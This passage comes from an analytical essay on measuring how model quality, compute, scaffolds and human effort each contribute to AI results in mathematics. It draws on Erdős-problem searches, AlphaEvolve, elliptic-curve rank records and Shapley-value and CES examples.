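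Training can move the two measures in opposite directions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases where reinforcement learning raises a model's success on the first attempt but lowers its coverage at 256 attempts. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 90 percent on a third of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. Its success on the first attempt rises from 5 to 30 percent, while its coverage at 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 percent to 33. Whether A has risen or fallen depends on how many attempts the accountant allows.

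### Why search needs a reliable checker

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, even if nobody knows which one. With Llama-3-8B on MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. With either method, the share of problems answered correctly rose at most from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same range. Majority voting will not select a right answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

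An imperfect checker also limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose p is 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed attempts. A thousand attempts then produce about one correct proof and ten false ones that the checker also accepts. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion, so a long search is useful only if the checker's false acceptance rate is well below p.

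If experts have to check every attempt, at a cost of v each, the expected cost per success rises from c/p to (c + v)/p, where c is the cost of an attempt before checking and p is its probability of success. At p = 0.001 and $100 of expert time per check, checking adds $100,000 to the expected cost of each success, regardless of the price of compute.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the answers from one large search were checked. In December 2025, the team ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems labelled "open" on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. An AI checker passed 212 of the answers, and human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of those.

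| Outcome | Number | Share of 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the AI checker and received a clear verdict | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Answered the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Of the 200 solutions, 137 were fundamentally flawed, although they had already passed one checker. Fifty more were correct answers to a misread or badly worded question. The longest and hardest step was checking whether the literature already contained solutions, as it did for eight of the remaining 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include both new and old solutions and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

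A proof checker such as Lean solves the first of these difficulties. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test in which the AI writes its proof in one sealed environment and a checker verifies it in a separate one. The checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated theorem from permitted axioms, so false proofs should almost never pass. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended question. The test may understate a model's ability, because some correct arguments rely on published results that nobody has yet written in Lean.

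### Trying more problems

The same formula applies to a search across problems. A laboratory that tries 1,000 problems, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, has a 63 percent chance of solving at least one. If the success rate stays at 1 percent, increasing the number of problems from 100 to 4,000 raises the expected number of solutions from one to 40, with the same model and the same compute per problem. Total compute also rises 40-fold, so there would be no residual in a growth account that included it, but someone who saw only the announcements would see a 40-fold improvement.

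Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". In October, OpenAI gave both numbers when it reported 372 results from about 4,000 problems, but measuring a trend requires at least two such figures for comparable lists. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list for their own test in advance. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems from the 652 that were still open. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

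GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent, and the other four models solved none. If every attempt used the full $300, Astra's cost per success was about $10,000. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's score runs from about 0.4 to 10 percent, and its lead over the other models could easily be luck. But later models will be comparable with these five because the problems and the budget stay the same.

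A success rate can also mislead when there is no fixed list of problems. In an earlier search that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, an AI agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in one Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5 percent. That is close to Astra's rate, but the collection included variants and parts of problems, and nobody had selected it for difficulty, so comparing the two rates gives almost no evidence about which system is better.

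### Evolutionary search

Some search systems build on their best earlier attempts instead of starting afresh each time. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with others that serve as inspiration.
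2. It puts them into a prompt, and a language model proposes changes to the code.
3. It runs the changed program, and the evaluator scores the result.
4. It stores the program and its score, so that later rounds can build on the better ones.

In mathematics, the programs the model writes are usually search procedures themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that one slow call to the language model can produce a procedure that tests millions of candidates with little compute. The number of attempts therefore depends on whether one counts model calls or candidates.

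On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and improved on it about 20 percent of the time. Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. Results got worse when they used only a small model, and also when every attempt started from the same initial program. FunSearch, the system's predecessor, needed millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. That difference can't be attributed entirely to stronger models, because AlphaEvolve also edits whole files and uses much richer prompts.

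Georgiev and colleagues come closer to measuring how many extra attempts make up for a weaker model. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. Its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less, so if the calls were of similar length, its cost per success was 7 to 15 times lower. The cheap model tended to need proportionally more calls on harder problems, and on one of these it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a cheap model sometimes beat runs that used only expensive ones, possibly because the cheap model produced different approaches.

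Running more threads in parallel found good constructions sooner but used more calls in total. In an evolutionary search, attempts build on earlier results, so an attempt that starts before others finish can't use what they find. If the attempts were independent, running them in parallel instead of one after another would not change the expected number of calls.

A laboratory can also get much of the benefit without an evolutionary algorithm. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested three methods, with a $20 budget each, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The second sampled programs independently and kept the best, and the third showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems,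 and the third method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the AlphaEvolve ablations, because the problems differ. On several of the nine problems, every method reached nearly the same value, which leaves little room for a better search to help. The gap was large on the 11-dimensional kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve had found 593, while both simple methods stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, reports that its search design helped with several models. Its comparison with AlphaEvolve also had to rely on published figures.

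Changing what the programs searched over had a larger effect than changing the search method. On one inequality, where lower values are better, all the methods improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then expanded the problem to include functions that no number of extra attempts could have found under the old formulation. All three methods they tested then reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

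### The elliptic-curve records

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is an example of computation extending a human idea. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to construct all its solutions in fractions (apart from at most a finite number). Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In 2006 Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28, and it took another 18 years for him and Zev Klagsbrun to find one of rank at least 29.

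In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that they used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both know the field well. Searchers have since found thousands more curves at these ranks and three of rank at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

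These records are easy to check. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302*, the entry for rank 31, lists 31 independent points, and the mathematician Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* lists 32 points for one of the newer curves. Anyone can put the points into the equation and check that they are independent with a standard calculation. A false claim would not last long, so people can search on a huge scale without experts reading every candidate.

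Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who found two of the three rank-32 curves with Elkies and Klagsbrun, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. Conventional programs must have done nearly all of that work, because asking a language model about each curve would have cost $100 billion even at a millionth of a cent per call.

All the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique, which slices a particular surface to produce curves likely to have high rank. In terms of the formula, Elkies raised p, and the searchers of 2026 mostly raised k. Li also raised p somewhat, or at least found more places to search, by discovering several other surfaces that work about as well. An account that started in 2024 would leave out Elkies's idea, because both the old and the new searches already used it.

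The counts also suggest how quickly returns diminish. Thousands of curves are known at rank 30 but only three at rank 32, a fall of very roughly 1,000-fold, or about 30-fold per rank. If that continued, a search ten times as large as all searches so far combined would have about a 63 percent chance of finding a curve of rank 33. Lewis Combes, who helped find the third rank-32 curve, told Quanta Magazine that after the August announcements he had half expected a new record every week from some unpublished method. No new records came, and he sees no hint that anyone has such a method.

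## How much does human effort add?

Human effort is harder to measure than compute because an hour of it can contribute almost nothing or decide whether a search succeeds, as Elkies's idea did for the elliptic-curve records. A useful account of human effort therefore has to include what people did as well as how long they took.

### The stages of human work

| Stage | What a laboratory could log | Why hours mislead |
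|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Every problem considered, who picked it and why | A decisive choice can take minutes |
| Stating it | The exact prompt, definitions and any formal statement | One missing definition can waste a whole run |
| Building the scaffold | Code version, tools, token limits, engineers' time | One scaffold can serve many later problems |
| Steering the run | Every message to the model, with its time | One hint can matter more than weeks of checking |
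| Checking | Every answer read, by whom, for how long, with what verdict | Hours rise with the number of wrong answers |
| Writing up | Drafts, authors and hours | Custom may demand work that the result didn't need |

Google DeepMind's work with its research agent, Aletheia, includes examples of most of these stages. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that several of their papers grew out of a larger internal test, in which the models made no progress on most problems without help. On one problem, a model found some constants in arithmetic geometry for a special case. The researchers then asked Aletheia for the general case, which it solved. Deciding to ask took them almost no time, but it depended on their having seen which problems the models could handle.

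Stating a problem badly can waste experts' time. In DeepMind's search through the Erdős problems, most of the technically correct answers addressed a different question from the one intended. Feng and colleagues say that confusion over definitions was a common cause, because nobody had given Aletheia the conventions listed on the Erdős website. Copying them into the prompts might have taken an afternoon and saved experts much more time later. It would not have fixed every case, since at least one of Erdős's own published statements was flawed.

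The value of a hint during a run can be measured by how much it reduces the expected number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hint raises a model's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.1 per attempt. At $1 an attempt, the expected cost of a solution falls from $1,000 to $10, so the hint helps as much as 100 times the compute would, even if it took a minute to type. A laboratory could measure this effect by repeating the run many times with and without the hint. Anthropic could test the message telling its model not to give up on AES this way.

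In the Erdős study, checking took more people than any other task. Aletheia ran from 2 to 9 December 2025, and by 21 December a team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, had cut the candidates to 27. Specialists then examined those and consulted outside experts. This work reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, and the number fell to four when someone found an earlier solution to one of the remaining problems. The study credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions but doesn't report their hours. If we guess that each spent 40 hours, the total would be 720 hours, or 180 for each new solution. Much of that time went on wrong answers and literature searches, so a more accurate model would have reduced the hours needed.

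The researchers also wrote all the final papers themselves, because they believed that only people can be accountable for a paper's contents. Those hours count as effort spent on publication, since they did not help to find the proofs.

Papers often omit even simple details about how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that test language models, found that only 18.4 percent of full texts gave the date of the test. Among full texts on reasoning models, 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was switched on.

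### Prompts and tools measured in compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) expresses the benefits of prompts, tools and scaffolds as compute-equivalent gains. As in Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models, these gains are multiples of training compute, not inference compute. Many of the figures are lower bounds because the paper relies on published results. For example, if a model with tools beats a plain model trained with 20 times as much compute, the gain is more than 20.

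| Technique | Gain, in training compute | Inference cost, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 | 1 |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 | 10 |
| An agent scaffold (LATS), on a coding test | over 10 | about 80 |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 200 |

Most of the techniques studied had gains above fivefold, but several also used far more inference compute. A growth account that includes inference compute should credit part of those gains to compute. The verifier, for instance, produced at least a 26-fold gain but used 200 times as much inference compute. Gains also vary widely by task. Training a model on human examples and preferences produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on following instructions but none on many other language tests.

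Davidson and colleagues estimated the cost of any extra training, typically below 1 percent of the original training cost, but did not estimate the cost of human labour. Their figures therefore can't provide a labour elasticity, because a technique with a gain of 20 might have taken one researcher a weekend or a team a year.

### Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds more directly, testing three of them on five models with 139 questions that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two added separate planning steps, and one of them also had a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed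 by 6.

On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did, although Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as wrong reduces it to 14 points. The ReAct agents also had somewhat different tools, and all the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planning step unusually helpful. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found the opposite pattern. Among seven models on its multimodal tasks, higher-scoring models varied less between scaffolds, but with so few models the correlation of −0.57 could easily be chance.

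METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared polished commercial scaffolds with the simpler ones METR uses in its tests. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the best. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7 percent of the time and Codex beat Triframe 14.5 percent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token limit barely changed its result.

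METR suggests that commercial scaffolds such as Codex are designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. Some of these scaffolds' value may therefore appear only when a person is guiding the work.

Other comparisons found large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Starace cites earlier work in which more thorough elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on another software test from 33 to 62 percent. These results are compatible with METR's if a poor scaffold lowers scores a lot but an elaborate one scores only slightly higher than a decent one. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models, which may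 have been enough to get most of the benefit. The labour elasticity would then be high for the first few weeks of work and low afterwards.

*DeltaScience* (2026) found that the scaffold mattered more than the model. On a set of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around the HY4 model added 11.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Replacing the model inside a fixed scaffold changed the score by 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another. But one of those comparisons was between HY4 and its Flash version, and a much older model would presumably have shown a larger gap. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and chance. This is more systematic than comparing a few pairs, but the shares still depend on which models and scaffolds the study includes.

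In research mathematics, Feng and colleagues gave the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly to Deep Think, which uses the same base model without Aletheia's scaffold. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia. The comparison probably overstates the scaffold's contribution, because the researchers chose only problems Aletheia had solved, and it might have missed some on a second try. Deep Think also succeeded on the prompts behind three of five research papers, where the two systems used similar compute.

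Aletheia's scaffold also saved human labour, since its built-in verifier rejected most of the 700 answers before anyone had to read them. Counting only the extra problems solved would leave out this benefit.

### When the scaffold does the task

A scaffold can also do so much of a task that the score no longer measures the model inside it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people in a story believe or want. Each builder saw 5 percent of the questions with their answers and could revise its scaffold before a test on the full set.

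| Scaffold around GPT-5.4-mini | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.488 |
| Built by Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 0.711 |
| Built by Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.793 |
| Built by Opus 4.7, high effort | 0.807 |
| Built by Opus 4.7, extra-high effort | 0.856 |
| Designed by people | 0.939 |

The effort here is the builder model's reasoning, so the rise from 0.711 to 0.856 came from compute, not human work. The best scaffold designed by people still scored higher, but without knowing how many hours they spent, we can't compare their effort with the compute. A stronger target model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less than half as much on average, and the scaffold lowered its score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test.

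Many of the scaffolds answered questions with ordinary code. One built by Opus 4.7 did so for practically every question and scored 0.879, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing to the score attributed to it. Counting only the tokens GPT-5.4-mini used during the test would make Opus 4.7's work appear as a large rise in A.

Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, tested the same idea on a system that turns written requests into edits of a 3D scene. The test used 88 cases and nine models, ranging from one small enough to run on a laptop to Claude Fable 5.1. When the models had to work out the whole edit, they scored between 27 and 89 percent. Gowda then had an ordinary program identify the objects and, where the request was unambiguous, the operation. Scores rose to between 85 and 90 percent, with the smallest model gaining 58 points and Fable gaining one.

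Comparing the models inside the first system would suggest that years of model progress added 62 points, while comparing them inside the second would suggest almost no gain. The program also depends on people naming the objects in advance, and Gowda did not measure how much effort that takes. Naming unlabelled objects was the only task where better models still scored clearly higher, rising from 67 to 100 percent, though it had only nine test cases.

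Gowda measured only one domain, and open problems in mathematics probably offer less scope for this approach, because nobody knows in advance which steps will prove an unsolved conjecture, whereas a programmer can write code to find an object in a labelled scene. The mathematical work that ordinary programs can do reliably is mostly calculation and checking.

### Registers and scales of autonomy

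Terence Tao started a public register of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which labels the human involvement in each as significant or not. In the version that *From Solvers to Research* analysed, about half of the contributions had significant human involvement. A quarter had little, and no one had found a comparable earlier result. The remaining quarter also had little human involvement, but comparable literature existed, and in most of those cases someone had known about it beforehand.

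Feng and colleagues propose rating work by who did it and by its mathematical significance. The first rating is H for primarily human work, C for collaboration or A for essentially autonomous work, and the second runs from 0 to 4. They rated the paper on constants in arithmetic geometry A2 (autonomous and publishable) and most of their new Erdős solutions A0. They also propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card" that lists the important prompts and what the humans and the AI each contributed. According to the card for one paper, Aletheia provided the outline and crucial ideas, and the human authors worked out the details and devised simpler proofs.

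Level A uses "autonomous" in a narrow sense, since people still chose the questions, checked the answers, corrected minor errors and wrote the papers. Feng and colleagues also warn that mathematicians have an incentive to exaggerate the AI's part because doing so attracts publicity. Such exaggeration would credit human labour to A.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) proposes levels from 0, with no AI, to 4, where an agent runs experiments by itself while a person steers and audits. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the development of a language model, rates each task separately from 1 to 5. Its contributors gave their own tasks ratings from 2 to 4, and saw more scope for autonomy in operations than in design. Rating each task is more useful for growth accounting, because it shows which stages of the work have passed from people to AI. But none of these levels can replace L in the equation, because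 a move from C to A doesn't show how many hours people saved or how much their remaining help mattered.

### Work that moves from people to models

Models do a growing share of this labour. According to OpenAI, Tao now uses AI to search the literature, write code, make plots and run calculations. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), a project on equations for plasmas, Gemini wrote the initial proof and Claude helped turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, while the mathematician mainly checked the work.

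When a model takes over a task, the work counts as compute instead of labour. Suppose a laboratory solves as many problems as it did last year, but models now do half the work that people did then, which takes 5 percent more compute. With the earlier elasticities of 0.5 for compute and 0.3 for labour, the changes in inputs alone would multiply output by 1.05^0.5 × 0.5^0.3 = 0.83. Since output stayed the same, A must have risen by about 20 percent.

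That rise means the laboratory now needs less of its measured inputs, but it may not reflect a better model. Last year's model might have been able to do the same work if anyone had asked it to. Giving the old model those tasks would show whether it could.

The bias reverses if nobody logged the human work. Suppose experts used to read each proof without recording their time, and a model now writes a Lean version instead. At Binder's average costs of $110 to find a proof and $940 to write one in Lean, recorded compute per result would rise about 9.5-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, A would appear to fall to a third of its former value. Conversely, if staff do more unlogged steering and checking each year, the extra results will appear as growth in A.

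### The literature as a free input

A laboratory's accounts also omit the human work behind published mathematics. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to the "solved" column, mostly through literature searches, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. The label "open" had not been a reliable sign that no solution existed. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that it roughly meant at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it.

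Nine of the 13 successes in DeepMind's Erdős study turned out to have earlier solutions. Aletheia found the published solution in five of these cases and apparently worked out an answer independently in the other four. Feng and colleagues checked its reasoning logs for signs of copying but could not rule out "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without acknowledging the source.

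A free input biases the estimated growth of A only if the input grows or people use it better. If useful mathematical literature expanded by 4 percent a year and had an elasticity of 0.5 (both guesses), it would add about 2 percent a year to A, which is trivial compared with the gains of 2026. Better access could matter much more. Feng and colleagues found that training their model to use search tools substantially reduced obviously invented references, while internet access alone was not enough. If a laboratory adds such a tool and doesn't count the literature as an input, all of the benefit appears as growth in A.

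The literature can also lower the residual. Feng and colleagues concluded that the Erdős problems they resolved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Once AI systems have worked through such problems, the remaining ones will be harder. The same model with the same budget will then solve fewer, and A will appear to fall unless the accounting adjusts for difficulty.

Researchers would have to vary the literature a model is trained on to estimate the literature's contribution directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with human discoveries. Training two otherwise similar models, one on mathematics up to 1990 and the other up to 2020, would show how much the theorems from those thirty years help a model solve later problems.

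## Can the shares be added up when the inputs depend on each other?

Varying one input while holding the others fixed shows what that input adds, but the answer can change if the others are fixed at a different level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory gives an old model and a new one the same 100 problems, first with a small compute budget and then with a large one.

| | Solved on small budget | Solved on large budget | Gain from larger budget |
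|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| New model | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| Gain from new model | 15 | 40 | |

Going from the old model on the small budget to the new model on the large one adds 50 solutions. There is more than one correct way to divide these between the model and the budget. If the laboratory changes the model first, the model adds 15 (30 percent) and the budget adds 35. If it changes the budget first, the budget adds 10 and the model adds 40 (80 percent).

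The answers differ because the inputs interact. The new model alone adds 15 solutions, and the larger budget alone adds 10. The other 25 appear only when the laboratory makes both changes. The Shapley value, which averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, splits those 25 equally, so the model gets 27.5 solutions (55 percent) and the budget gets 22.5.

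Solow's equation has no interaction term because it describes small changes. If the model and the budget each moved only a tenth of the way, and scores changed evenly in between, the model alone would add 1.5 solutions, the budget alone 1.0 and the interaction 0.25. The interaction would then make up 9 percent of the gain instead of half. A statistical agency that measures growth every year can mostly ignore the interaction, but it is too large to ignore when comparing two AI systems whose budgets differ a hundredfold.

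The size of an interaction also depends on whether growth is measured in plain counts or logarithms. In the example, the new model multiplies the number of solutions by 2.5 on the small budget and by 3 on the large one. Its share of the growth in logarithms is therefore 51 percent if it comes first and 61 percent if it comes second, compared with 30 and 80 percent in plain counts. If the new model had solved 50 problems on the large budget instead of 60, the order wouldn't change its share in logarithms, but its share in plain counts would still range from 38 to 75 percent.

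Some interactions remain however performance is scaled. If the new model did worse than the old one on a small budget and better on a large one, no rescaling could make its effect the same on both. Toby Ord found a similar pattern among several OpenAI models, whose curves of performance against spending crossed.

### Adding human help

A third input raises the number of possible orders from two to six. Suppose the four scores above came from runs without expert help, and the laboratory repeats those runs with an expert advising the model.

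| | Small budget | Large budget | Small budget, expert help | Large budget, expert help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 20 | 12 | 26 |
| New model | 25 | 60 | 35 | 80 |

All three changes together add 70 solutions. Each input comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two.

| Input | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution | Shapley value | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
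| Model | 15 | 54 | 33.5 | 48% |
| Compute | 10 | 45 | 26.5 | 38% |
| Expert help | 2 | 20 | 10.0 | 14% |

The contribution of expert help varies tenfold with the model and the search budget. A laboratory that tested its experts with the old model on a small budget would conclude that they hardly matter, and might stop using them just before their help would have added 20 solutions.

### The objection in principle

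Some critics think calculations like these try to answer a question that has no answer. The economist Richard Nelson asked in *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting* (1973) whether the method had led to new understanding or a dead end. He developed the criticism in a 1981 essay, summarised in Issues in Science and Technology's *Technology and Growth*, arguing that new equipment brings new technology into firms and that educated workers help firms learn to use it. If capital, education and technology are complements, growth in one raises the contribution of the others, and dividing up the credit makes little sense. Growth accounts have since become more complex, and Hulten (2009) describes versions in which capital and productivity affect each other.

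The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar objection to studies of heredity in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted 2006). If two men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. That method fails when one man only prepares mortar for the other, because a volume of mortar can't sensibly be weighed against a number of bricks. Lewontin thought it equally senseless to split a person's height into inches that came from genes and inches from the environment.

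Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead, asking how much of the difference in height between people went with differences in genes and how much with environment. Lewontin replied that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. A trait can be entirely heritable in one population and still change completely when the environment changes.

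The four original scores show how large this effect can be. If a leaderboard has equal numbers of runs in each of the four combinations, the choice of model accounts for 53 percent of the variation in scores. If 99 percent of the runs use the small budget, split equally between the two models, the choice of model accounts for 90 percent. Compute would seem unimportant on the second leaderboard only because almost all the runs used the same budget.

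Lewontin allowed one exception, which is when the difference between any two gene types is the same in every environment. The effects then add up, and their sizes no longer depend on which genes and environments are common. Their shares of the variation still depend on this, because a factor that hardly varies explains little. He warned against assuming that effects add up, partly because a study of a narrow range of environments tends to underestimate interactions. For example, the survival curves of different gene types crossed repeatedly in data on fruit flies raised at three temperatures.

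### What can still be measured

The philosopher Robert Northcott agreed with much of this criticism but thought that causes could still have measurable strengths. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), he defines the strength of a cause as a difference between two outcomes:

strength of C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here E is the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level we compare it with, and W is everything else, which we hold fixed. The strength of a cause depends on C₀ and W, so it has no single value. But it is well defined once we state both, even for one plant or one theorem.

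Northcott gives the example of a farmer choosing between better fertiliser and better plant breeds. In his invented figures, one fertiliser upgrade adds 7.5 units of height and one breed upgrade adds 2.5, so the farmer should buy the fertiliser. But a more modest fertiliser upgrade adds only 3 and a more ambitious breed upgrade adds 5, so between those two the farmer should buy the breed. An analysis of variance on the same plants ranks fertiliser far ahead of breed, so a farmer who relied on it would choose wrongly in the second case.

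In the AI example, switching to the new model gains a mathematics department 15 solutions if its budget is small and 40 if it is large. The Shapley value of 27.5 is wrong in both cases. To predict what will happen if a department with the new model moves from the small budget to the large one, a forecaster needs the new model's scores with each budget, 25 and 60, not a share of past progress.

Nelson and Lewontin therefore seem right that no fact settles how much each input contributed to a joint result. The effect of each input can still be measured, and forecasts need only those effects. The more serious limit is that each effect holds only under the conditions in which it was measured. A gain of 40 solutions on one set of problems, with one scaffold, may not carry over to other problems or scaffolds.

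### Why fairness is not causation

The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley devised his rule in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms, which can be restated for AI inputs:

- **Efficiency:** The shares add up to the whole gain, here 50 solutions.
- **Symmetry:** Two inputs that add the same amount to every combination of the others get equal shares.
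- **Null player:** An input that never changes the score gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** If the problems consist of algebra and geometry, an input's share for algebra plus its share for geometry equals its share for the full set.

These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but some have little support as claims about causes. Causal effects don't have to add up to the total. With only two inputs, the symmetry condition makes the rule split the interaction equally. But the 25 extra solutions required both changes, and no experiment could show that half of them came from the model.

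The shares also depend on how finely we divide the inputs. Suppose a proof needs a model, compute and human help. Each then has a Shapley value of one third. If we divide human help into choosing the problem and checking the proof, and both are necessary, each of the four inputs gets a quarter. The human share rises from a third to a half, although the human work is the same.

Each term in the average is still a real effect, so the Shapley value is a reasonable summary if a reader insists on one number. It is more useful alongside the smallest and largest contributions, which show how much the share depends on the order in which the inputs are added. For example, an input with a 55 percent share might contribute anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, depending on the order.

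### How easily can one input replace another?

How much the order matters depends largely on how well the inputs can substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising firm uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent. A common production function keeps σ constant, and is therefore called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on compute C and human labour L, it is

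Y = [½ C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = C^0.5 · L^0.5, in which a large enough increase in one input can offset any reduction in the other. As σ approaches 0, it becomes the Leontief function, Y = min(C, L), in which the scarcer input limits output and adding more of the other doesn't raise it. The table starts with one unit of each input, then raises compute 16-fold and labour 2-fold.

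| | Results, more compute only | Results, more labour only | Results, both | Compute's share of log growth, if added first | If added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, σ = 1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 80% | 80% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 50% | 77% |
| Leontief, σ = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0% | 100% |

With a Cobb–Douglas production function, the shares can be added up in logarithms because they don't depend on the order in which the inputs are increased. With a Leontief function, compute gets either none or all of the credit, depending on that order. In the case between these two, unlimited compute with no extra labour would only double the results.

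An elasticity measured today can also mislead when σ is below 1. In the middle case, 1 percent more compute initially produces 0.5 percent more results. After compute has risen 16-fold with no extra labour, another 1 percent produces only 0.06 percent more.

Repeated attempts by an AI model can fit either extreme. When success is unlikely but possible, a better model and more attempts substitute for each other, as in Cobb–Douglas. But if the old model has no chance of solving the problem, no number of attempts with it will replace the better model.

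### Automation in the US economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a model with limited substitution to a whole economy. They treat output as the product of many tasks. Within each task, a machine can fully replace a person, but the tasks themselves are complements, with a σ of 0.3. The tasks that the economy performs worst therefore limit total output, and Jones and Tonetti call them weak links. Their main equation is

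TFP growth = baseline + capital's income share × (growth of machine productivity − growth of human productivity)

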